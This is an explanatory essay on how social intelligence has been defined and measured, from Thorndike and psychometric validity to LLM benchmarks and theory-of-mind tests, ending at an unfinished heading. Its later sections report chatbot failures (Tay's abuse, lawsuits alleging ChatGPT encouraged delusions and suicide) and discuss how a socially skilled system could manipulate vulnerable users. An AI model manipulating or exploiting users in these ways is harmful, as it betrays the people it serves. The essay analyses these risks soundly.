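# Why language systems need social intelligence, and how it has been defined

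## What is being defined, and how a definition can be tested

Social intelligence is, roughly, the ability to understand other people and act well with them. Psychologists have tried to define and measure it in humans since 1920, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a definition. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have applied the term to language systems, which are programs that read and write human language, such as chatbots and writing assistants. Most of these now run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

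People who ask a language system to be socially intelligent usually want it both to understand others and to behave appropriately. *PerSo* (2026), a study of how language models handle persuasion, condenses earlier definitions into understanding the mental states of others and acting appropriately to reach social goals. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review, likewise pairs a cognitive side with a behavioural one. Before testing anything, researchers still have to decide which mental states count, what "appropriately" means and whose goals matter.

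### An example message

Suppose a user of a chatbot writes: "My manager called my talk 'interesting'. Should I send the same slides to the client?"

From the words alone, a system could infer only that somebody gave a talk, that a manager described it with a mildly favourable adjective, and that the slides might have a second use. It could reasonably answer yes.

A tactful friend who knew something about offices would hear more in the remark. Managers who dislike a talk sometimes call it "interesting" because the word commits them to nothing, so the remark may hide a criticism. The friend would also consider that a manager has power over the user, and that slides that suited colleagues may not suit a client. The user probably wants to avoid embarrassment in front of the client, and perhaps also to find out how the talk really went. Finally, the friend has to decide how to say this. "Your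 manager hated it" would be unkind and could easily be false. A better reply would admit that the word is hard to read from outside and suggest asking the manager what to change for the client before sending anything.

The friend does not know that the manager meant "interesting" as a criticism, since some people say it sincerely. A good reply keeps both readings open, which makes it hard to mark replies right or wrong. Psychologists have still built test items on the way meaning shifts with the relationship between speakers. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, a review of such measures, describe one in which people read a remark one speaker makes to another, then pick a different pair for whom the same remark would mean something else.

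Three other ideas overlap with social intelligence. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions, emotions and other mental states to oneself and others. It would let the friend suspect that the manager was unimpressed, but the friend would still have to know how offices work and decide what to say. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. It would help the friend respond to the user's nerves, but would be much less help in working out what the client expects from a set of slides. Politeness is a matter of manners, and a courteous reply such as "Of course, good luck!" could still send the user into a bad meeting.

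### How psychologists test a definition

Researchers cannot observe social intelligence directly, so they infer it from behaviour or test scores. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) is the classic account of how to argue that a test measures a construct.

An operational definition, which says what procedure measures the thing defined, appears to offer a way round the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the idea to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations that measure it. Bridgman accepted that length by ruler and length by light signal are therefore strictly two concepts. Most philosophers and psychologists now regard his position as extreme. Cronbach and Meehl use hunger to show why. A researcher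 can define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate, which everyone can measure, but a researcher who means the body's need for food will object that hours without food don't account for how much energy the animal has used.

Operational definitions are still useful as a starting point, because a rough measure can lead to a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers later proved so much more consistent than touch that they became the standard, and people came to regard touch as unreliable.

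To find out whether a test measures the intended construct, psychologists look at how its scores relate to scores on other tests. They usually summarize the relationship between two tests with the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To compute it, they express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, multiply each person's two results, and average the products. The correlation is close to 1 if people who do well on one test also do well on the other, close to 0 if there is no tendency either way, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other.

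Suppose 200 people take four tests, the first three of which are meant to measure social intelligence. In the first, they handle a difficult conversation with an actor while observers rate them. In the second, they look at photographs of two people and judge how the two are related. In the third, they answer written questions about social situations, such as what a manager meant by a remark. The fourth is a vocabulary test, used as a proxy for academic intelligence, which is what ordinary IQ tests measure.

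| | Role-play | Photographs | Written questions | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1 | | | |
| Photographs | 0.57 | 1 | | |
| Written questions | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1 | |
| Vocabulary | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1 |

Scores from the role-play and photograph tests correlate at 0.57, although the two procedures have little in common. This is evidence of convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same construct agree. Both tests correlate at only 0.09 with vocabulary, which is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure does not merely repeat a measure of something else. The written questions lack both kinds of validity. They correlate far more strongly with vocabulary than with the other two social tests, so a researcher who relied on them would mostly be ranking people by vocabulary.

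Studies have had mixed results on whether tests of social intelligence measure something distinct from academic intelligence. In a 1989 study reviewed by Weis and Süß, Barnes and Sternberg had people judge from photographs whether two people were a couple or strangers, and which of two people was the other's supervisor. Scores correlated with self-reported social competence but not significantly with academic intelligence. Other nonverbal tests did not have the same success. In 1978, Keating gave people three verbal tests of social intelligence and three academic tests, and found that the social tests correlated no better with each other than with the academic ones.

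A test can fail because it correlates too highly with measures of something it is not meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, formally required tests to avoid this, and the early tests of social intelligence were their classic example of failure.

Low correlations between tests are hard to interpret. In 1998 Davies, Stankov and Roberts compared a video test of social perception with a test of recognising emotion in faces, and Weis and Süß report a correlation of −0.09, which is almost zero. Social and emotional intelligence may be separate, or one of the two tests may be poor. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two supposed measures of one construct disagree, one cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct.

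A reader can find the pattern in four tests by eye, but for forty, researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, behind many correlated scores. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Factor analysis* credits the method to Charles Spearman, who noticed that schoolchildren's scores on seemingly unrelated tests rose and fell together and proposed a general mental ability to explain it.

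In its simplest form, the method treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder specific to that test. The invented table comes from two uncorrelated factors, one social and one verbal. Role-play has a social weight of 0.8 and a verbal weight of 0.1, photographs have 0.7 and 0.1, the written questions 0.2 and 0.8, and vocabulary 0 and 0.9. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their social weights plus the product of their verbal weights. For the written questions and vocabulary, this is (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.72.

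A researcher has to work in the other direction, from the correlations to the weights, and would need more than four tests to do so reliably for two factors. The calculation yields only numbers, so someone also has to look at which tests have large weights on a factor and decide whether "social" is a fair name for it. In a plain-language guide, the Institute for Work & Health distinguishes exploratory factor analysis, which searches for groupings in the data, from confirmatory factor analysis, which checks a grouping that a theory has predicted.

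An apparent factor may be a by-product of the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a way of measuring it, and people who are good at multiple-choice tests will tend to do well on all of them. They propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and comparing all the correlations. In a 1990 study by Brown and Anthony, described by Weis and Süß, participants rated their own social behaviour and personality, were rated by their peers, and took a test of general intellectual ability. Factor analysis gave one factor for academic intelligence, one for all the peer ratings and one for all the self-ratings, so it separated the ratings by who had made them and did not separate social behaviour from personality.

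### How researchers test language systems

Researchers compare language systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the psychologists' logic by treating a model's capability as a construct, so several benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should agree to some degree if they measure the same thing.

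In a static test, the system answers questions about a finished text. For the message about the talk, it might have to choose the most likely of four readings of "interesting". In *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the system ranks three candidate responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order matches the experts' order. This makes scoring easy, but choosing a good reply from a list is a different task from writing one. *PerSo* measures even the behavioural half of social intelligence by choice, with the model picking out the response that actually persuaded somebody.

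In an interactive test, the system has a conversation with a person or a second model playing the user. The user might become defensive, or mention in the third message that the client is an old friend of the manager, and the system has to adapt. According to Qi and colleagues, a test of one ability gives a clear result but only about a narrow area, while an open-ended conversation draws on many abilities at once, so when it goes badly nobody can tell which one was missing.

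Free-form replies also need somebody to mark them. Human marking is expensive. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators. A cheaper alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Wang and colleagues tried four such judges on 152 comparisons, each with four possible verdicts: the first reply was better, the second was better, both were good or both were poor. The judges agreed with the experts' verdict 43 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for individual human annotators and 25 per cent for random guessing. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may have narrowed. Even so, a social score from an LLM judge means little until somebody has checked that judge against people.

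These judges also have a subtler problem, which Campbell and Fiske found in human testing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the models' rankings, where a psychologist would correlate people's scores. In a subset of benchmarks with different scoring formats, they asked what best predicted agreement between two benchmarks. Benchmarks were much more likely to agree if both used an LLM judge. After accounting for that, whether they were meant to measure the same concept no longer predicted agreement.

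Desai and colleagues also found that scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, much as scores on the written questions in the invented table tracked vocabulary. Some of this overlap may arise because stronger models tend to be better at everything, which the study did not control for. The study's eleven concepts do not include social intelligence.

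### Precise and holistic

A definition of social intelligence for machines must be precise enough that a researcher can tell from it what to measure. It must also be holistic, meaning that it leaves out nothing essential. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure* that AI still lacks a definition that is both.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels in going from a concept to its measurement. The first is the broad concept, which includes everything people mean by it. The second is an explicit definition, which fixes what to measure and why. The third is the instruments, such as guidelines for raters and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. A research team that goes straight from the broad concept to the instruments still makes choices about meaning, but makes them in scoring rules that few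 outsiders will read. For example, "replies tactfully" is a broad concept, whereas two raters could look for "mentions the possible criticism without asserting it, and suggests a step to take before sending the slides" and mostly agree on whether a reply does so.

That second wording also doesn't work for a user who is grieving or haggling over rent, and widening it to cover them brings it back towards "replies well". Bean and colleagues found the same difficulty across the field when they reviewed 445 benchmarks. About 78 per cent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They advise giving a precise operational definition, stating which aspects it excludes, and measuring the parts separately where the phenomenon has parts.

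Splitting social intelligence into parts makes the definition more precise, but somebody then has to show that the list is complete and that the parts belong together. If skill at interpreting "interesting" and skill at wording the reply were uncorrelated across systems, that would count against a single underlying ability. It would not rule out a single score, because some useful scores are composites. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which adds up five signs that need not correlate. Anyone who defines social intelligence therefore has to say whether it is a single ability or a composite, because high correlations among the parts are evidence for a single ability but are not required of a composite.

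## The argument that language systems need social intelligence

Researchers give several reasons why language systems need social intelligence, and they don't always distinguish between them. Li and colleagues cite six works for the view that social intelligence is a prerequisite of human-like AI. One of these, by Radfar and colleagues (2020), is about detecting hate speech. Hovy and Yang (2021), in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, report that the study improved detection by up to 5 per cent by including information about who was friends with whom. That is a good reason to give a hate-speech detector such information, but it has little bearing on what human-like AI would require.

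There are at least three separate arguments that language systems need social intelligence. One starts from how language works, another from the jobs people give to chatbots, and another from the nature of human intelligence. An objection can weaken one of them without weakening the others.

### The argument from language

1. What a speaker means depends partly on who is speaking to whom, in what setting and for what purpose.
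2. A system that ignores these facts will misread some messages and write some unsuitable replies.
3. People want language systems to handle language about as well as people do.

Conclusion: language systems need to take the social side of language into account.

Hovy and Yang compare research on language processing to economics before the 1970s. Economists then assumed that people act rationally on the available information, which kept their models simple but left out much of how people decide. Hovy and Yang argue that language researchers have similarly treated language as if it only carried information. They divide what this leaves out into seven factors. The table gives an example of each, adapted from their paper.

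| Factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Speaker | A translation makes a 20-year-old German woman sound like a 75-year-old American man |
| Receiver | A child asks where the sun goes at night and gets an answer from celestial mechanics |
| Social relation | A filter removes a slur that close friends are using as a joke |
| Context | A man announces that he has never smuggled animals, although nobody asked |
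| Social norms | A eulogy mentions only that the dead man did not stand out |
| Culture and ideology | A writer adds "please" to a request to a close friend, which is normal in North American English but awkward in Arabic-speaking cultures |
| Communicative goal | Somebody recruiting for a project exaggerates the payoff, and a system takes the description at face value |

Hovy and Yang use the work of the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how people can mean something other than what their words literally say. In 1975 Grice proposed that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the situation calls for. A speaker can openly break one of these rules. If somebody says "Take your time, I love waiting for you", the listener notices that the remark is almost certainly false and looks for a meaning that would make it sensible,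 most likely a complaint.

The manager's "interesting" is similar, because a manager who admired the talk would normally have said more. How much the listener should infer from it depends on how freely this manager usually gives praise.

Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, add two layers to the seven factors: the exchange between people and the system, and the system's effects on society. During the exchange, for example, a system has to decide whether and when to reply, and poor decisions make the conversation stilted or rude.

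Many language tasks need little social intelligence. A program can extract dates from invoices without information about people's relationships, and Hovy and Yang accept that treating language as pure information has worked for several applications. But they expect facts about the speaker and receiver to help with most tasks. They think social relations and context will matter more in dialogue than in sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by the attitude they express. It is hard to predict where this information will help, though, since they also cite a study in which information about users' social networks improved sentiment analysis.

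These premises also don't establish a need for social intelligence. The hate-speech detector improved because researchers gave it an extra piece of data, which doesn't mean it began to understand friendship. Conversely, a chatbot that understood office life perfectly would still not know what this particular manager is like, because the user's message doesn't include that information. Besides data, Yang and colleagues want systems to show emotional intelligence, cultural competence and an ability to take other people's perspectives. This is reasonable for open-ended conversation, where a designer cannot list in advance which social facts will matter, but the argument gives no reason to require it of the invoice program.

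### The argument from use

1. People use language systems for counselling, tutoring, company and negotiation.
2. In such work, a social mistake can do serious harm.
3. Whoever builds a system for such work should equip it to avoid serious harm.

Conclusion: systems that do such work need enough social intelligence to avoid these mistakes.

Some of these uses are older than ChatGPT. In October 2022, a month before its release, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) listed tutoring systems, AI-assisted counselling and software that helps run group discussions. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) describes text agents that encouraged empathic conversation in online chatrooms, and robots that motivated stroke patients and supported the care of elderly people.

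Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, is a well-known example of social failure. According to Hovy and Yang, the company expected it to talk like a 19-year-old American girl. Users with racist and sexist views began talking to it, and it soon produced the same kind of abuse. Yang and colleagues mention a more serious kind of failure, in which a system tells a suicidal user to kill themselves.

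*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

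Even if courts accepted every allegation, greater social intelligence would prevent only some of the alleged harms. Dangerous medical advice may come from ignorance of medicine. Encouraging a delusion looks more like a social failure, because a perceptive person would notice that agreeing was making matters worse. But a company could prevent part of that harm without improving its model's understanding of people, by directing anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line, keeping children off the service, or declining to offer it for counselling.

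The argument therefore depends on how much such measures miss. A rule that looks for the word "suicide" will overlook a user who writes only that their family will soon be better off. To catch that message, a system has to work out what the user might mean, which takes social intelligence. It also has to respond usefully, and a warm reply that agreed with the user would be worse than a clumsy reply that didn't agree.

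These cases cannot show how often chatbots hurt or help people. To find out, researchers would need to assign some people to use a chatbot and others to go without, then compare how they fare. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would not be enough, because heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it.

### Whether current models lack the ability

Researchers who call for special datasets and training methods usually assume that current models lack social intelligence and will not gain it through general improvements. This goes beyond the claim that language systems need social intelligence, because a system can need an ability it already has.

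Sap and colleagues provided early evidence for this assumption by testing GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, on two existing sets of questions. Each question in the first set, SocialIQa, describes an everyday situation and offers three answers. In one example, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. The correct answer is to let Aubrey know that they are appreciated. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is more likely to be Aubrey's plan.

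The researchers gave GPT-3 up to 35 solved examples before each question and counted the option it rated most probable as its answer. On 1,954 questions, the best version got 55 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People scored more than 30 percentage points higher than the model. GPT-3 also scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about anyone else, as the Aubrey example suggests.

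The second set, ToMi, uses stories modelled on the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists devised for children. In the test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that she will look in the basket. Each ToMi question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. GPT-3 got 90 to 100 per cent on factual questions, such as where the object really was, but at best 60 per cent on questions about where somebody would look for it or think it was.

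Sap and colleagues suspected the training text was to blame. Books and news articles leave out what every reader already knows, and tend to follow one main character. They include the words the writer chose but not the alternatives, and they don't show whether readers understood. The largest version of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, so the researchers doubted that larger models would be the most effective remedy. GPT-4, which they added in March 2023, also scored only 60 per cent on ToMi's questions about mental states.

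Comparisons between language systems and people depend on which people take the test. Li and colleagues gave a sample of SocialIQa questions to GPT-4 and to paid online workers, with three workers per question. GPT-4 scored 70.8 out of a possible 100, well above the average worker (55.8) but well below the best (80.0).

Results on false beliefs varied just as much at first. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty new tasks, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis, and found that it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman, however, showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 passed many standard tasks but failed when small changes removed the false belief. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character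 could see the popcorn.

Newer models do much better. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models with a task in which a character thinks an object is in a blue container, but it is really in a red one. The model has to estimate how likely the character is to look in each. Knowing where the object is can distort people's estimates, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 put the probability that the character would look in the blue container at about 100 per cent in every condition, while the older GPT-4o's estimates ranged from 43 to about 77 per cent.

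Because models may have seen well-known tests during training, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new tasks that use the same kinds of change as Ullman's. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The reasoning models handled altered tasks and wording consistently better. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that they have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. Users would be satisfied with that reliability for most practical purposes.

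Language models still get many of the harder questions about social situations wrong. *ZenGen* (2026) tested 20 models on a new benchmark of 3,481 questions about mental states, social interaction and norms. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 72 per cent right. The models averaged 94 per cent on questions with one correct option and 56 per cent on questions with several. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that models notice one social cue and miss others. The scoring may explain part of it, since a model that finds two of three correct options gets no credit. The researchers also rewrote questions to make them harder and used models to decide which to keep, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary conversation.

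The same results bear on whether social skill comes with general capability. Yang and colleagues thought it unclear whether models would develop social abilities without specific work on them. That doubt now looks weak for simple false-belief questions, since GPT-5, a general-purpose model, gets almost all of them right. General-purpose models also scored highest on the ZenGen team's benchmark. But the team trained its own models on social reasoning too, and one with 27 billion parameters had the highest average score across five benchmarks of all the models compared. Such training may teach the style of the questions along with the skill, but the result suggests that it can add something general improvement had not. In *Social Arena*, Wang and colleagues go further, claiming that social skill is separate from problem solving.

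Anyone who still argues that models lack social intelligence therefore has to say which part they lack, and can no longer use the false-belief test about Sally and her ball as an example.

### The argument from human-likeness

1. Human intelligence evolved largely because it helped people to live in groups.
2. Social abilities are therefore central to human intelligence, and reasoning and problem solving grew out of them.
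3. A machine with human-like intelligence must have whatever is central to human intelligence.

Conclusion: social intelligence is a prerequisite of human-like AI.

The claim about evolution is known as the social intelligence hypothesis, and Nicholas Humphrey's 1976 essay on the social function of the intellect is an early statement of it. A related idea, Machiavellian intelligence, stresses competition, with individuals evolving ever greater skill at making alliances. In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) favour a broader version, in which the human brain allows people to coordinate and build up shared knowledge, so that groups can survive in places as different as the tundra and the Kalahari. In their view, solving puzzles and playing chess bring no evolutionary advantage in themselves but are by-products of abilities that do.

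Even if human intelligence arose this way, engineers may be able to reach the same abilities by another route. Feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, but engineers can build aircraft without first learning how to insulate them. Yang and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the long-standing observation in AI that many human accomplishments are easy for machines and many simple human tasks are hard. They give social awareness as a main example of the hard tasks, while machines outperform people at tasks that need patience or logic. If reasoning depended on social ability, machines should not have been able to acquire reasoning first.

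Edmonds and Gershenson make a more specific argument about the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a person who converses with it cannot tell it from a human. Edmonds and Gershenson assume a long version of the test, in which the tester can return to earlier topics and check for consistency. To pass, the machine would need the huge stock of shared knowledge that people accumulate growing up in a culture. No designer could write all of that in, so the machine would have to learn it by spending a long time among people. It would also have to keep learning, because the conversation itself adds to what both sides are supposed to know.

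They support the contrast between designing and learning with a mathematical argument. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose we number all programs and all inputs. For any number *n*, there is a correct table of which of the first *n* programs stop on which of the first *n* inputs, with 1 for stopping and 0 for running forever. But no program can produce the correct table for every *n* when given only *n*. If one could, we could find out whether any program stops on any input by generating a large enough table and looking up the entry, which contradicts Turing's result.

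A learner can still arrive at the correct table. It starts with every entry at 0, runs each program for more and more steps, and changes a program's entry to 1 when that program stops. After some finite time every entry will be right, but the learner cannot tell when this has happened. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that learning is fundamentally different from computation.

The example supports a weaker conclusion. The learner is an ordinary program, and it succeeds where the other program fails because it never has to declare its answer final. Edmonds and Gershenson expect this to dissatisfy formalists, but they consider the difference the central point. In any case, the learner works alone, so the proof cannot show that learning must be social. They rely on the claim about culture to support that.

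LLMs complicate that claim. They learned about offices and eulogies from text that people had written, rather than from knowledge coded by hand. One could call that training a kind of upbringing, although Sap and colleagues' complaints about books and articles give reason to think it a poor one. Edmonds and Gershenson also expected that people would eventually notice if a system had stopped learning, much as a person who cannot form new memories may seem normal only at first. Designers have begun to work on this problem. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a growing role for learning while a model is in use.

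The remaining argument is close to a matter of definition. People are social, so a machine without social intelligence would not be much like a person. How much that matters depends on whether anyone wants a human-like machine. Edmonds and Gershenson themselves recommend drawing on many kinds of intelligence, including those of insects and plants.

### The danger of manipulation

Social intelligence is a benefit in all three arguments, but a system that reads and influences people well can also manipulate them. Hovy and Yang's example of pursuing a communicative goal is a speaker who wins someone over to a project by exaggerating the rewards and leaving out the difficulties. Thorndike's 1920 definition already included the ability to "manage" people.

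Language models have been good at writing persuasive text for some time. Li and colleagues showed annotators pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which they preferred. The annotators preferred GPT-4's arguments 98 per cent of the time and its replies in persuasive dialogues 96 per cent of the time. The study did not measure whether the texts changed anyone's mind. More direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, which found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model affected users' own views.

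Researchers have not always paid attention to this danger. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* covers 176 publications on systems that interpret human behaviour, and 45 per cent of them do not mention ethics or risks. Those that do mostly discuss legal matters such as privacy and largely overlook deception. Yang and colleagues do warn that socially aware systems could encourage over-reliance and echo chambers and help people spread misinformation.

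The objection is strongest against the argument from use. Lonely or distressed users are the most likely to be hurt by a clumsy chatbot and the easiest to exploit. Greater social skill would make a chatbot less likely to hurt them through clumsiness but better able to exploit them, for instance by making them feel guilty about ending a conversation.

One possible reply is that manipulation is not social intelligence, because acting well with people includes respecting their interests. A test based on that definition would have to check whose interests a response served. *PerSo* has models pick out the response that persuaded somebody, and would give the same credit whether that person was persuaded to see a doctor or to hand over their savings. A better reply is that a system needs some social understanding to avoid manipulating people by accident, because without it the system couldn't tell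 that a user felt under pressure. The builder would still have to control what the system uses that understanding for.

### How strong a claim each argument supports

The argument from language applies to more systems than the other arguments do, but it often implies that they need only a little social intelligence. If a task depends on what people mean, the system needs some social information and a way to use it. A hate-speech filter may need only one more column of data, whereas a general chatbot needs something much closer to a tactful friend's understanding.

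The argument from use supports a stronger claim about systems for counselling or companionship. Such a system needs to recognise distress that the user only hints at and respond well over many messages, unless its builder can show that simpler safeguards are enough. Because this skill could also be used to manipulate the user, the builder has to ensure that the system uses it for the user's benefit.

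Only the argument from human-likeness justifies calling social intelligence a prerequisite, and only for people who want a machine that resembles a human. This argument also requires the most complete definition of social intelligence, because such a machine would need whatever social intelligence people have, and psychologists have been trying to define that since Thorndike.

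## Thorndike's definition of 1920

Before Thorndike, the philosopher John Dewey defined social intelligence in *Moral Principles in Education* (1909) as "the power of observing and comprehending social situations". He complained that moral education in schools had shrunk to lessons about particular virtues. Dewey thought children needed the habit of picturing how people live together, and could acquire it from ordinary subjects. History and arithmetic could both help them understand present-day society, but schools set arithmetic problems on interest and brokerage without explaining the business behind them.

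This is broader than understanding what a manager meant by one remark, but Dewey did not think it was enough for morality. He also wanted schools to develop "social power", meaning trained capacities of control, and "social interests", the aims that intelligence and power should serve. The phrase "social intelligence" was still used in moral education in 1911, when Herbert Lull published the article *Moral Instruction Through Social Intelligence*.

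Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, credit Thorndike with coining the term, but Dewey had already used it in his book. A later chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* (2019) credits Thorndike with popularising it, which fits the dates better.

### The wording

Thorndike defined social intelligence in "Intelligence and Its Uses", an article for the general readers of Harper's Magazine. He divided intelligence into the ability to understand and manage ideas (abstract intelligence), physical objects (mechanical intelligence), and people (social intelligence). Somebody can have a lot of one kind and little of another. For example, Thorndike wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman.

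Thorndike defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls ...". The phrase after the dash may only restate what it means to understand and manage people. Weis and Süß quote the sentence with "and" in place of the dash, which makes acting wisely an additional requirement.

The difference matters because Thorndike also used "manage" for ideas and machines, where it means little more than handling something competently. Machines have no interests to harm, but a person can manage other people very competently while harming them. The phrase about acting wisely can rule such a person out if it adds a requirement, but if it only restates the rest of the definition, there may be nothing in it that does.

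### Understanding, managing and acting wisely

Understanding people is cognitive and involves working out what they feel, want and believe, while managing them means influencing them. "Act wisely" adds a value judgement, because somebody has to decide what the wise course would have been.

A skilled swindler has the first two abilities. Suppose one sells worthless shares to a widower. The swindler notices that he is lonely and distrusts banks, visits every week, and waits for him to bring up his savings. The swindler has understood the widower and got him to hand over the money, but few people would call this acting wisely.

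A perceptive but tactless friend meets only the understanding part of Thorndike's definition. At dinner, the friend correctly sees that the hosts have been quarrelling, but spoils the evening by asking what the quarrel was about.

A person can also manage people without understanding them. Soldiers obey an officer because of rank, even if the officer has no idea what they think. A guest at a funeral in an unfamiliar religion can act wisely by keeping quiet and copying the other mourners, without understanding much of what they are doing or influencing anyone.

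"Wisely" is the hardest of these words to turn into a scoring rule. It could mean prudently, in which case a swindler who is never caught has acted wisely. It could also mean with proper regard for everyone affected, but then raters who disagree about morality will score the same behaviour differently.

Thorndike would probably not have tried very hard to separate intelligence from morality here. In a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, he guessed that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill, taste and temperament would agree in about ninety per cent of cases if they asked only which was mainly involved, but might seldom agree if they tried to make the division absolute. He thought it unwise to spend much time separating intelligence sharply from knowledge, persistence or moral qualities. That is sensible advice for describing people in general,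 but the swindler combines strong intellect with poor character, and anyone marking a test has to choose which of the two to score.

Later psychologists often avoided part of the problem by leaving out "manage". In a 1973 review, Walker and Foley defined social intelligence as the ability to understand others and act wisely in social situations. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, attribute much the same wording to Thorndike. Kihlstrom and Cantor keep "manage" but replace wise action with "adaptive social interactions", which can include an interaction that is adaptive for the swindler but not good for the widower.

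Thorndike's definition, applied to the message about the talk, would require a chatbot to see that "interesting" may hide a criticism, to get the user to check with the manager, and to do this wisely. It does not specify what would be wise if the reply that best protects the user's meeting with the client also hurts the most to read.

### What later definitions kept

In a 1930 paper on measures of social intelligence, Ruth Strang divided it into a knowledge aspect and a functional aspect, which she said were "not necessarily related". Researchers measured knowledge with pencil-and-paper tests. They used real situations, rating scales, questionnaires and photographs to find out how people actually behaved. Strang thought both kinds of measure needed more testing.

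Many psychologists defined social intelligence by only one of these aspects. Moss and Hunt's 1927 definition, "the ability to get along with others", covers only behaviour. Wedeck's 1947 definition, the ability to judge correctly the feelings, moods and motivation of individuals, covers only judgement. In 1987, Cantor and Kihlstrom redefined social intelligence, also in cognitive terms, as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world.

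According to Weis and Süß, only Vernon's definition of 1933 specified both a cognitive and a behavioural side, as Thorndike's had. Vernon included knowledge of social matters and insight into the moods or personality traits of strangers on the cognitive side, and getting along with others and being at ease in society on the behavioural side. His definition is more specific than Thorndike's and drops the requirement of wisdom.

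The swindler and the tactless friend show how much the choice of definition matters.

| Definition | What it covers | Skilled swindler | Tactless friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1920 | Understanding and managing people, acting wisely | Depends on the meaning of "wisely" | Meets only the first part |
| Moss and Hunt, 1927 | Getting along with others | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Vernon, 1933 | Social knowledge, insight into strangers, getting along, ease in society | Qualifies | Meets only the cognitive part |
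| Wedeck, 1947 | Judging feelings, moods and motivation | Qualifies | Qualifies |

Thorndike's definition is the only one of the four with a word that could exclude the swindler. Wedeck's is the easiest to test, because a judgement about somebody's mood can be right or wrong. But under it, the friend who ruined the dinner counts as a success.

Kang and colleagues think that Thorndike's definition is appealing partly because it includes both understanding and behaviour, and that researchers have found social intelligence so hard to measure partly for the same reason. "Acting wisely" covers a wide range of behaviour, and even a narrow part of it, such as calming somebody down, involves several steps. A person has to choose an approach, carry it out, watch whether it is working and switch to another if it isn't.

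### Whether good judges of people also act well

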